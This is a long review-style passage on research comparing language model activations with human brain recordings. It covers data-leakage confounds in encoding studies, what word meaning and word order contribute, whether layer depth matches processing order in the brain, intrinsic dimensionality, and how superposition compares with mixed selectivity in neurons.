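In one of the experiments, the untrained network's best layer for 6 of 10 random starting points was the input layer, which comes before any attention or feed-forward step. This is strong evidence against the idea that a transformer's design makes it brain-like, at least on these recordings. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate (the number of words per sentence or per brain image) accounted for over 98% of what the untrained network explained in each of the three datasets.

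Trained models capture more, but simple features also account for much of their success. The next table shows how much the simple features overlap with the trained GPT-2 XL. For the passages with contiguous splits, the simple features include position, word rate and static GloVe embeddings.

| Recordings | Overlap with the wordless baseline, shuffled splits | Overlap with simple features, contiguous splits | Places where GPT-2 XL significantly improved on the simple features |
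|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, passages | Over 80% | Over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| ECoG, sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| fMRI, stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | None |

The figures for the stories are the least reliable because GPT-2 XL explained so little there that the formula divides by a number close to zero. Small datasets also put large models at a disadvantage, since a regression with 1,600 features picks up more noise than one with five. The table may understate what GPT-2 XL could contribute with more data.

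Calling word position a confound also assumes that it has nothing to do with language, which may be wrong. In the ECoG experiment, activity at many electrodes rose from the first word of a sentence to the eighth, and the researchers who recorded it took the rise as a sign that readers were building up meaning. Simply counting the words predicts the same rise. Hadidi and colleagues leave open whether the brain was responding to position itself or to content that accumulates with it. In either case, predicting the rise does not show that a model builds meaning as a reader does.

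### Word meaning and word order

If word vectors contribute more than length and position do, the next question is what they capture in a sentence. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used the recordings of people reading the passages. They fitted a regression to predict brain responses from GPT-2 XL's activations for the original sentences. Then they gave the model altered versions of the test sentences and used its activations to predict people's responses to the originals. One sentence, about why beekeepers should conserve plants that produce pollen, became "it beekeeper's interest plants pollen" when reduced to nouns and pronouns, and "in every to that" when reduced to function words.

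| Text given to GPT-2 XL | Correlation with brain activity | Drop from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 | – |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 | 8% |
| All words in reverse order | 0.27 | 24% |
| Content words only | 0.28 | 20% |
| Nouns and pronouns only | 0.21 | 42% |
| Function words only | 0.06 | 83% |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 | 11% |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 | 13% |
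| A sentence on the same general topic | 0.11 | 68% |
| A random sentence | 0.01 | 98% |

Reversing a sentence's word order destroys its grammar but lowers the brain score by only a quarter. The score falls almost to zero when the content words are removed. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the match between model and brain depends mainly on the meanings of words, and much less on syntax.

Kauf and colleagues used shuffled splits, however, and some of their results look like effects of the leak. Replacing a sentence with its neighbour from the same passage barely changed the score, but replacing it with a sentence from a different passage on the same topic cut the score by two thirds. A regression that had mainly learned to recognise passages would produce this pattern. It could also recognise a passage from scrambled words, but not from function words such as "in every to that". In the same-passage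 condition, more than half of the sentences had stayed in their original places, because the test set often contained only one sentence from a passage. Kauf and colleagues repeated the test with larger test sets, which left 17% in place, and found the same pattern. But those sets were still shuffled, so the repetition does not rule out the leak.

Results from contiguous splits partly support their conclusion. Feghhi and colleagues added features to their regression in order of complexity. Length and position accounted for 39% of the variance GPT-2 XL explained in one passage experiment and 61% in the other. Adding static word embeddings raised these figures to 81% and 90%. Vectors for each sense of a word, such as the two meanings of "mouse", then added a few points, as did a measure of sentence structure.

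But the passages don't separate meaning from syntax well. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate alone accounted for about 55% of what GloVe embeddings explained, and over 80% of what a purely syntactic representation explained. Kauf and colleagues are probably right that word meaning matters more than syntax for scores on this dataset, but we can't tell from these recordings whether that holds for the language network in general.

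### A small part of each vector

The reanalyses show that a few features can account for most of a score. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) measured how much of each language-model vector an encoding model needs. They used ECoG recordings of nine people listening to a podcast, recordings from electrodes inside the brains of three people watching the film *Cars 2*, and fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories. They studied models including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3, and tested predictions on contiguous stretches of words or on separate stories.

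They first fitted a ridge regression to predict activity at all the recording sites at once from all the entries of a model's vectors. If *X* holds the vectors and *W* the fitted weights, the predicted activity is *XW*. They then looked for the few patterns across recording sites that make up most of this predicted activity. If the first *k* patterns are the columns of a matrix *V*ₖ, the columns of *WV*ₖ are the *k* directions in the model's activation space that produce them. They kept only the part of each vector that lies along these directions, fitted a new regression, and increased *k* until the predictions were about as good as they would get.

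Between 1% and 3% of the dimensions were enough to predict brain activity. For a vector of 1,600 numbers, that is 16 to 48 directions, and the average for the podcast was 20. Each direction is a weighted combination of many entries, so 20 directions can draw on more than 20 units. Discarding the other dimensions often improved the predictions slightly, presumably because it left less noise for the regression to fit.

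These were not the directions in which the vectors vary most, which are the ones that most strongly distinguish words inside the model. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation without using any brain data, and a regression on those needed hundreds of dimensions to do equally well. Models could therefore arrange words quite differently overall and still get good brain scores.

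The useful directions carry over from one person to another. When Paris and Finn found them using all but one participant and applied them to the person left out, they needed only tens of dimensions to make predictions nearly as good as they could get. Directions from one dataset also helped with another, but less. In all three datasets, these directions carried more accessible information than an equal number of principal components about a word's position in its sentence and the uncertainty of GPT-2's next-word prediction. They also carried more information about the loudness of the speech, although the models had received only transcripts. Some properties of the words must correlate with loudness, and a regression can use those to predict how the brain responds to sound.

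Paris and Finn do not know why the number of directions is so small. The models may lack much of what the brain represents, or the recordings may be too coarse to show more than a few dozen distinct patterns. If the recordings are too coarse, even a perfect copy of the listener's brain would appear to match in only a few dozen dimensions. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) found that the correlations between models and fMRI recordings remained with fewer dimensions and were specific to models trained on human language. This makes it unlikely that the match is an artefact of having so many dimensions to choose from.

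### The language of the training text

Comparing results across languages is another way to separate what a model has learned from the simple properties of a text. Guo, Wu and Yiu's *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* compared LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, which have the same architecture and number of weights. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English, while about 55% of Baichuan2's was Chinese. The brain data came from 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers, who each listened to about 100 minutes of *The Little Prince* in their own language. The table gives the correlations as a share of the noise ceiling, with the multilingual model XLM-R for comparison.

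| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 85% | 50% | 70% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 59% | 85% | 54% |
| XLM-R | 83% | 82% | 81% |

Each model best fits the speakers of its main training language. English speakers' brains are therefore not inherently easier to predict, though research done almost entirely in English might have suggested they were. Word position and word rate can't explain why the best-fitting model changes with the speakers' language, because both models received the same words in the same order. The models divide text into tokens differently, which may contribute, but the most likely cause is what they learned in training.

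The title of Guo, Wu and Yiu's paper overstates the case against typology, the grammatical type of a language. They measured the distance between two languages as the share of grammatical features on which the two differ, which is 0.21 for English and French and 0.48 for English and Chinese. Even after they allowed for the share of each language in the training text, models fitted the brain less well when the listener's language was grammatically further from the model's main one. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three languages. The researchers who made the recordings also scanned each language group at a different institution, so differences between scanners could look like differences between languages.

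### Children's exposure and new sentences

Other experiments strengthen the case for brain-model similarity, though the reanalyses affect some more than others. One addresses the objection that language models learn from far more text than any child hears. Hosseini and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. By the higher estimates, a child hears roughly 100 million words in the first ten years of life. On the fMRI recordings with passages, the version trained on 100 million words scored about as well as the fully trained GPT-2, while the versions trained on 1 million and 10 million words scored significantly lower.

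The model went over the 100 million words repeatedly and processed nearly 1.9 billion tokens in total, so its training was less child-like than it sounds. In a second experiment, a version that had processed about 105 million tokens from a much larger collection still scored well below the fully trained model, and the score levelled off only at about a billion. Hosseini and colleagues also used shuffled splits. Hadidi and colleagues object that, under those conditions, their wordless baseline, which has no training text, scores as well as a fully trained GPT-2 XL. A high score on this test therefore cannot show that a model has learned as a child does. The steady rise in score from 1 million words to 100 million suggests that training adds something, but measuring how much would require repeating the experiment with contiguous splits.

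In 2024, Tuckute and others used a language model to choose sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses in the brain's language network. When new participants read them, the network's activity rose or fell as predicted. Guo, Wu and Yiu cite the experiment as causal evidence that models and brains share representational structure. Leakage between neighbouring sentences cannot explain the result, because both the sentences and the participants were new.

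The experiment shows that choosing different sentences changes the brain's response, and that a model can predict the direction of the change. This causal evidence is limited because it does not identify which property of the sentences is responsible. An odd or difficult sentence might produce a stronger response than a familiar one, and a model can register difficulty without processing the sentence as a person does.

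### What remains with stricter controls

In *Open reviews*, Samuel Nastase (2025) accepts the criticism of shuffled splits but warns against extending it to the whole field. Most of the larger studies, including those from the groups of Huth, Caucheteux and Goldstein, used contiguous splits or entirely separate stories. Nastase, who has co-authored several such studies, admits that his selection is biased. But Hadidi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 28 studies that used other recordings and finding that only one had shuffled its data.

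Nastase also considers Schrimpf and colleagues' datasets small and much of their material unlike ordinary reading. The localizer may add to the problem because it selects voxels that respond strongly to sentences in general, whereas an encoding model needs voxels whose responses differ between sentences. If the selected voxels respond almost equally to every sentence, a model can predict little except effects like position. Hadidi and colleagues accept that this may have favoured their simple features.

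The link between word prediction and brain scores has held up better in larger studies. Caucheteux and King, using contiguous splits, found it in 102 people. Antonello and Huth found it with five hours of podcasts per person, but they doubt that it shows prediction in the brain. Hadidi and colleagues found only that the datasets that made the link famous do not support it, and they describe the wider evidence as mixed but leaning towards a positive relationship.

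Many studies since 2016 have controlled for word rate, but few have controlled for position. In 2023, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth noticed that fMRI signals drift over roughly the first 100 seconds of a story and left that part out of their tests. Using long stories and a film, Paris and Finn found that the directions most useful for predicting the brain carry information about position in the sentence. The problem therefore affects longer material as well as short passages.

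The best evidence that more than position is involved comes from Jain and Huth's early experiment, in which replacing the preceding words with random ones made predictions worse. Position and word rate cannot explain the loss, because both stayed the same, as did the current word. The network also received at most 19 preceding words, so it received no information about how far into a story each word came.

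## Whether the order of a model's layers matches the order of processing in the brain

Jain and Huth's experiment indicates that listeners' brains and language models both combine a word with the words before it, but the two could do so in different steps. Researchers have looked for a shared order across the cortex, where deeper layers might match areas further from the ears and eyes, and across time, where deeper layers might match later activity within a single area. A model could match the brain's order in one of these ways but not the other.

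The idea of matching layers to brain areas came from research on vision. In language, layers do not seem to correspond to areas in any simple way. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The Temporal Structure of Language Processing in the Human Brain* that middle layers predict best in all the language areas. If language worked like vision, early layers would best predict the areas that analyse speech sounds, and late layers those that work out what a sentence means. The researchers looked at timing instead, since the loops within a patch of cortex might do at successive moments what a transformer does in successive layers.

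### The timing of activity in four language areas

In the full version of this study, published in 2025, Goldstein and colleagues used their earlier ECoG recordings of nine patients listening to a half-hour podcast. They chose four areas on the left side of the brain. One is the middle of the superior temporal gyrus (the ridge along the top of the temporal lobe), which lies near the auditory cortex. The front of the same ridge, the tip of the temporal lobe and Broca's area are further along the route from sound to meaning.

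They fitted a separate regression for every combination of electrode, layer and time lag. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and the 161 lags ran from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. For each layer, they found the lag at which it best predicted brain activity, then correlated these lags with layer depth. A high positive correlation means that deeper layers tend to predict later activity best.

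They analysed predictable and surprising words separately. The predictable ones were the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had ranked as most likely, and the surprising ones were 1,808 words that were not among its top five guesses.

| Area | Electrodes | Depth–lag correlation, predictable words | Depth–lag correlation, surprising words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
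| Front superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Tip of the temporal lobe | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

For predictable words, three of the four areas showed a clear order. At the tip of the temporal lobe, the best lag moved from about 100 milliseconds before the word began for the first layer to about 400 milliseconds after for the last. The lags were closer together in the front of the superior temporal gyrus, which fits earlier evidence that areas further from the auditory cortex combine information over longer stretches of speech. Llama 2 gave similar results. Vectors built from explicit linguistic categories, with one level each for sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning, showed no significant order.

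In the middle superior temporal gyrus, the order of layers did not significantly match the order of processing for either kind of word. This may be because GPT-2 starts from written words and has no stages for processing sound. Columbia University's *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages* describes a match between the auditory cortex and a recurrent network that takes in audio.

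Layer 22 predicted activity in Broca's area best overall. The other layers' timing might have reflected their similarity to layer 22, so Goldstein and colleagues removed from each layer's vector for a word the part that pointed in the same direction as layer 22's vector for that word. The layers' timing in Broca's area still followed the same order.

The correlations look more precise than they are. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the 48 layers are not 48 independent pieces of evidence. Goldstein and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the layers, which ignores this similarity. The figure for the tip of the temporal lobe comes from only six electrodes. A further analysis gives better support, because it allowed for differences between electrodes and between patients and still found that layer depth had a significant effect on timing.

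### Ten hours of audiobooks

Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, looked for the same order in many more models. They used magnetoencephalography recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They ran the regression in reverse, predicting a model's activations from the brain recordings at each moment around a word. For nine layers, spaced from 10% to 90% of the way through each model, they found the time at which the prediction was best and correlated that time with the layer's depth.

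Averaged over nine models, the correlation was 0.99. GPT-2 XL, the oldest model, had the lowest correlation, at 0.85. The nine included Mamba and RecurrentGemma, which carry a running state from word to word, somewhat as an LSTM does, so the order does not depend on the standard transformer design. Untrained versions of the models did not show the order, so it comes from training.

The correlation also depended on model size and context. In the Pythia family, whose models differ in size but have the same training text, it rose from a non-significant 0.44 for the model with 14 million weights to 0.96 for the one with 12 billion. When Llama 3.2 received only one word at a time, the correlation was 0.19, also non-significant. It rose to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context, with most of the increase in the first 50 words. Models with about 70 billion weights did not have much higher correlations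 than one with 3 billion.

A correlation near 1 shows that the layers peak in a consistent order, but it does not measure how far apart the peaks are. The regression also combined sensors from the whole head, so activity moving from one area to the next could produce the same result as successive steps within one area. The experiment therefore supports a shared order in time but does not show where in the brain it occurs.

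Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and models share a "computational path" as well as representations. They considered whether the predictability of words could explain the result. The correlation was 0.92 for the most predictable quarter of words and 0.83 for the most surprising quarter, but the pattern of peak times across layers did not differ significantly between the two.

### Whether deep layers match the next word

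A simpler explanation for these timing results is that deep layers partly represent the next word, which the brain responds to a few hundred milliseconds after the current one. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) cites earlier work on models that read from left to right, which found that information about the current word fades with depth while information about the next word builds up. A deep layer could therefore match later brain activity even if the brain does not process any single word in the model's order.

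This would explain why the order was missing when Llama 3.2 had one word of context, since one word is a poor basis for predicting the next, and why small models showed a weaker order. It would also fit the results for BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. Raugel and colleagues found that both matched the recordings about as well as newer models did but showed no significant order in time. Neither learns to predict the next word, so their deep layers should shift towards it less. The researchers' test with surprising words does not show whether this explanation is right, because it sorted words by how well the model had predicted them, not by how well it could predict the words that followed.

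Goldstein and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. They took the vector for each word from the position just before it, when neither the model nor the listener had received the word. The first layers would then mostly represent the previous word, and the last layers a guess at the current one. They created artificial layers by mixing the vectors of the first and last layers in gradually changing proportions. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order than the artificial ones. This rules out a steady blend of two words as the explanation, but a model could shift from one word to the next less evenly.

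If the order came from a shift towards the current word, it should weaken when that word is surprising, because GPT-2 XL's last layers then contain a poor guess at it. For surprising words, the order disappeared in the front superior temporal gyrus and weakened at the tip of the temporal lobe, but it barely changed in Broca's area, which makes Broca's area the best evidence for a shared order. GPT-2 XL's early layers also tended to match later activity there when the word was surprising, which Goldstein and colleagues suggested might reflect extra processing to correct a wrong expectation.

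### Distance from the auditory cortex

The best-known evidence that model layers match brain areas comes from *Contextual feature extraction hierarchies converge in large language models and the brain* by Mischler, Li and colleagues (2024). They compared 12 models of about 7 billion weights each with recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of eight epilepsy patients, who listened to 20 to 30 minutes of stories and conversations. Of these electrodes, 707 responded to speech.

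They used an electrode's distance from the primary auditory cortex to estimate how far along the processing route it lay. They grouped the electrodes in ten-millimetre steps, found the average best-matching layer for each group, and correlated that layer with distance. In models that did well on tests of reading comprehension and common sense, the best-matching layer tended to rise more steadily with distance. The correlation between a model's test performance and how closely its layers followed this order was 0.79. This second correlation was significant only when the models received at least 50 tokens of context, which agrees with Raugel and colleagues' later finding on timing.

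Better models also reached their best match in earlier layers, as if they built the same features in fewer steps. The correlation between test performance and the position of the best layer was −0.81. The 12 models were similar in size, so size alone cannot explain this shift. Other researchers found a similar shift in larger models.

Distance is a crude measure of processing order. In *Open reviews*, Nastase calls the results compelling but points out that Mischler and colleagues measured distance in a straight line through the brain. The temporal and frontal language areas lie far apart, yet the arcuate fascicle connects them directly. Nastase also suspects that averaging electrodes into groups inflated the correlations. The main analysis used only the activity within 50 milliseconds of the middle of each word, so it would miss later steps. A supplementary analysis that ordered the electrodes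 by how late they responded, instead of by distance, gave a higher correlation with test performance, 0.89. This partly answers the objection about distance, but makes it harder to distinguish an order across areas from an order in time.

Other evidence comes from fMRI, including Lei and colleagues' comparison of 14 models. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026) compared brain activity with a model that processes video. The early visual and auditory areas best matched the lower layers, while frontal and temporal language areas best matched the deepest. A match with sensory areas is expected in a video model, whose lower layers represent simple features of its input, such as those of the images, but a text-only model has no such layers.

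### Maps that barely change with depth

The strongest evidence against a match between layers and brain areas comes from *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, by Yang, He and colleagues. They used fMRI recordings of English, Chinese and French speakers listening to *The Little Prince*, which Guo, Wu and Yiu had also used. They divided each brain into 416 regions and predicted the activity of each region from the 12 layers of a multilingual version of BERT. Each test used a complete scanner run left out when fitting the regression, which avoids the data leakage that shuffled splits cause.

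All the layers produced much the same map, and most pairs of layers differed significantly in only a small share of the 416 regions. The regions that matched early layers best varied by language, and included the back of the superior temporal gyrus in Mandarin, frontal regions in English and visual regions in French. If the order reflected language processing in general, these regions should be similar across languages.

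Yang and colleagues checked whether the maps were alike simply because the layers were alike. They found that the vectors changed steadily with depth and that only neighbouring layers were very similar, so similarity between layers did not explain the similar maps. They suggest that the layers share some information, mainly about word meaning, and that this information produces most of the match with the brain.

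Their comparison with static embeddings supports the same conclusion. One such embedding, FastText, predicted brain activity slightly better on average than BERT's final layer did, in all three languages. Context was still of some use, because the final layer explained additional activity in 46 regions compared with BERT's own input vectors, which contain no context. The input vectors explained none that the final layer missed. But the 46 regions were not centred on the areas that combine information over long stretches.

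### Explaining the disagreement

Part of the conflict arises because the studies concern two kinds of order. Yang and colleagues tested whether layers match brain areas, while Goldstein and colleagues found an order in time within areas. Goldstein and colleagues also found that middle layers best predicted brain activity in every area they examined, which is closer to Yang and colleagues' result than to Mischler and colleagues'.

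The two findings could be compatible because fMRI is slow. Suppose Broca's area matches early layers just after a word begins and late layers 300 milliseconds later. A scanner that takes one image every two seconds would combine these moments, and all the layers would seem to fit about equally well. That could explain why no layer fit clearly best in many regions. It cannot explain why there was no order between regions, because fMRI distinguishes locations well and the study of video did find such an order with it.

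The choice of BERT may also explain the result, since Raugel and colleagues found no order in time for BERT either. To address this, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison of layers in English with GPT-2 and Mistral, which both read from left to right. GPT-2's layers also differed little. Mistral's differed more, but only in some parts of the brain, and they still did not progress from sensory to higher areas. Mistral had the best test scores of the 12 models that Mischler and colleagues examined, so a lack of ability is not a convincing explanation for its missing progression.

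The amount of context may matter more. Yang and colleagues gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, whereas the earlier studies found that a brain-like order depends on around 50 words or tokens of context. A short context also puts BERT at a disadvantage against static embeddings. The story is also simple, and context might have mattered more in a more ambiguous text.

Weak predictions could also hide real differences. The average correlations for large brain networks peaked between about 0.02 and 0.04, and each region combined many voxels that may have been best predicted by different layers. The best-predicted region was the primary auditory cortex, although the models received no sound. A simple factor such as the number of words in each image may explain part of this. That factor would be the same for every layer, so it would make the maps look alike.

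None of these reasons fully explains the missing order, so the layers of text-only models may have no general correspondence to brain areas. The evidence that layers match the order of processing in time is stronger, especially in Broca's area. To resolve the disagreement, researchers would need to compare the same models, with long contexts, against recordings that are precise in both space and time, and to separate the response to each word from the response to the next.

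### Two phases in a language model

Middle layers usually predict brain activity best, as Toneva and Wehbe first reported in 2019. To explain this, Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, propose that a model works in two phases. Its earlier layers combine words into increasingly abstract features of the text. Its later layers turn those features into a prediction of the next token, losing any that the prediction does not need. A listener has no reason to narrow the features down to a next token, so the brain should most resemble the model where the first phase ends.

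When a model processes the words "After the funeral she poured the coffee into a", a middle layer might represent who is acting, the mood of the scene and what is likely to come next. The last layer mainly has to rank possible next words, like "cup", "mug" and "flask".

To locate the change between phases, Cheng and Antonello measured each layer's intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent ways its vectors vary. This can be much smaller than the number of entries in a vector. For example, it takes three coordinates to describe where a point on a coiled wire is in a room, but the point can only move along the wire, so the wire's intrinsic dimensionality is 1.

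The distances between neighbouring vectors make it possible to estimate this number. For each vector, let *μ* be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the vectors are spread evenly over short distances, the estimate for *N* vectors is

*d* = *N* / Σ ln *μᵢ*

The median of *μ* is 2 in one dimension but only 1.07 in ten, because ten dimensions have far more room at slightly greater distances, so the second neighbour is rarely much further away than the first. Yang and colleagues used this estimate. Cheng and Antonello used an extended version that can compare more distant neighbours, which reduces the effect of noise.

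One study compared four models with fMRI recordings of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories. Layers with higher intrinsic dimensionality predicted brain activity better, and the correlation between the two across layers ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, depending on the model. The researchers also trained a linear predictor on each layer to guess the next token. In a version of OPT with 1.3 billion weights, layer 17 predicted brain activity best, and these guesses began to improve sharply at the same layer. The change was more gradual in Pythia.

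Cheng and Antonello examined a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights at nine points in its training to check whether both measures peak in the middle because of the way engineers build transformers. The peak in intrinsic dimensionality was not a fixed effect of the design, because it developed during training and changed position before settling at layer 13, where the brain score also peaked.

### How well the two-phase account holds up

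Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, extended the comparison to six language models, three speech models and ECoG recordings. If skill at predicting the next word explained brain scores, the layers with the lowest surprisal should have the highest brain scores, giving a correlation close to −1. For the language models, the correlation was −0.63 with fMRI and −0.31 with ECoG. Intrinsic dimensionality correlated with brain scores at 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG. When they used both measures to explain the fMRI scores, surprisal explained nothing beyond what intrinsic dimensionality already did.

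This adds to Antonello and Huth's case that next-word prediction is not what brains and models have in common. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the account, because any quantity that is highest in the middle layers would also correlate with brain scores. Cheng and colleagues tried to establish a causal link by training models to predict brain activity, which increased the layers' intrinsic dimensionality and the layers' information about meaning. This does not show that raising a layer's dimensionality would make it more brain-like.

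Yang and colleagues found no such match in multilingual BERT. Its intrinsic dimensionality peaked at the tenth of 12 layers and its surprisal fell most steeply in the last, while brain scores were highest in the middle layers. BERT is not trained to predict the next word, so its late layers may serve a different function. Yang and colleagues also measured dimensionality on the words of the story instead of on a broad sample of text. Even so, a general explanation of the middle-layer peak should cover BERT, because BERT was one of the models in which Toneva and Wehbe discovered it. In another partial exception, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used vectors for image captions to predict activity in visual areas of the brain, and found that the match was best after the phase of high dimensionality rather than during it.

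Marquardt and colleagues' experiment suggests a different reason for a peak between the first layer and the last. One person read stories and articles for about 51 hours, one word at a time, while 19 electrodes on the scalp recorded electrical activity. For each layer of Llama 3.1, the researchers trained a program to identify the word from half a second of the recording. Accuracy at telling apart words from the same passage was highest at the first layer, at 11.8 percentage points above chance, and fell to 7.6 at the last. Accuracy at recognising the passage rose from 1.0 point for the input vectors to 7.2 in the deepest layers.

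A middle layer may therefore score well because it still identifies the word and already reflects the passage. When the program could also use the recordings of earlier words, its combined score was highest at layer 9 of 32. Without those recordings, the score levelled off instead of peaking, so the evidence for this explanation is limited. It also comes from a single reader.

The two-phase account also makes the timing results harder to interpret. If a model's last layers mainly prepare its output, a listener's brain should have no equivalent for them. But Goldstein et al. and Raugel et al. both found that late layers match late brain activity. The match could come from features that persist into the last layers or from the brain's response to the next word.

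### The peak in conversation

None of these experiments compared models with brain activity during speaking. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (October 2026), Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino examined whether the peak also appears when people speak. Seven Japanese speakers each lay in an fMRI scanner and talked with someone outside it about everyday subjects, such as their families. The researchers compared the recordings with three models adapted to Japanese, with 8 to 21 billion weights, and fitted separate encoding models for speaking and listening.

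In the main model, a version of Llama 3.1, middle layers predicted activity best in both cases when the researchers averaged over the whole cortex. Predictions improved as the model received more of the preceding conversation, up to 32 seconds, the longest context tested. Intrinsic dimensionality again followed the brain scores closely across layers, as long as the models received at least four seconds of context.

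During speaking, the match between model and brain stayed high across layers in the areas that control movement and sense touch. During listening, it stayed high in the auditory areas, and in the primary auditory cortex it tended to rise again in the layers closest to the output. If early layers corresponded to early brain areas, the primary auditory cortex should have matched the first layers best.

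The profile across layers was similar for listening and speaking, even though a listener works from words to meaning and a speaker works from meaning to words. This similarity is easier to explain by what the middle layers represent than by a shared order of processing. The recordings were too slow to rule out an order within each word, because Nakagi and colleagues took one image per second and the blood responds even more slowly.

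## Single neurons and single model features compared

The comparisons so far used signals that combine many neurons and vectors that combine many units, so they are weak evidence about the individual parts. Electrodes that record single neurons, and methods that separate a model's activations into features, allow a closer comparison. But several of the best-known parallels at this scale are analogies rather than measurements.

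### Why one unit responds to several things

Researchers can study what a unit in a model does by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Often the inputs have nothing in common, and researchers call such a unit polysemantic. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described one in an image network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

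The usual explanation is that a network has to represent more features than it has units, where a feature is a direction in the model's activation space that corresponds to something recognisable in the input or output. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* explains that networks manage this by using overlapping directions for different features, which is called superposition. This invented example shows how four units could represent six features.

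| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal terms | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Football | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Computer code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each unit responds to three unrelated features, so its activation alone cannot show which one is present. The pattern across all four units can identify the feature if only one is present. If French text and computer code occur together, every unit has an activation of 1, and the same happens with legal terms and football. Superposition therefore works well only when most features are absent most of the time. This is usually true of text; few passages are about football, for example.

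Sparse dictionary methods are meant to reverse the mixing. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

*x* ≈ *c* + Σᵢ *fᵢ dᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *fᵢ* is its strength, which is never negative, and *c* is a constant vector. If *x̂* is the rewritten vector, training minimises

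‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *fᵢ*

The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the example, an autoencoder that had learned the six directions would represent the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 using only the French text feature.

The method cannot guarantee that its features are the ones the model uses. A longer list of features can split one feature into several narrower ones, and someone still has to work out what each feature stands for. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that the gain in interpretability over studying the model's own units may also be modest. A stronger test of whether the model uses a feature is to change the feature's strength inside the model and check whether the output changes as expected.

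### Mixed selectivity in the cortex

Neurons can respond to several unrelated things too. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a certain object in a certain type of test, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. When the monkeys made mistakes, the neurons' joint activity distinguished fewer combinations.

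Mixed selectivity in neurons may serve a different purpose from polysemanticity in model units, though the two look alike. Suppose a monkey should respond to a triangle in task 1 and to a circle in task 2, but not to a triangle in task 2 or a circle in task 1. If every neuron responds only to a shape or only to a task, no weighted sum of their activity can pick out the two correct pairs. The correct pairs contain the same shapes and tasks as the wrong ones, so the sums for the two correct pairs add up to the same total as the sums for the two wrong pairs. Adding a neuron that responds only to a triangle in task 1 lets a weighted sum separate them. Mixing of this kind adds dimensions to the activity, whereas superposition squeezes many features into few dimensions.

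Nastase and colleagues describe units in both brains and language models as having graded responses that depend on context and span several levels of language. This description fits either kind of mixing, so it leaves open whether brains and models mix for the same reason. Researchers are also far from building a comparable dictionary for a human brain. They can record every unit in a model for as much text as they like, while the largest human recordings cover hundreds of neurons for about an hour.

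### Concept cells, curve detectors and multimodal neurons

Some neurons, which researchers call concept cells, appear to specialize in a particular concept, such as a person. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients' medial temporal lobes, the inner region that includes the hippocampus. One neuron responded to varied photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else. Another responded to photographs and drawings of Halle Berry, also an actress, and to her written name. Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*, cite a 2009 discovery of neurons that responded to "Luke Skywalker" regardless of the sense involved.

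Concept cells are probably less specialised than they look. An experimenter can show a patient only about a hundred pictures, so a neuron that responded to just one of the 10,000 or more things a person can recognise would hardly ever be found. Experimenters do find concept cells, so each one probably responds to more than one thing. Quian Quiroga and colleagues later estimated that a typical concept cell responds to between 50 and 150 things.

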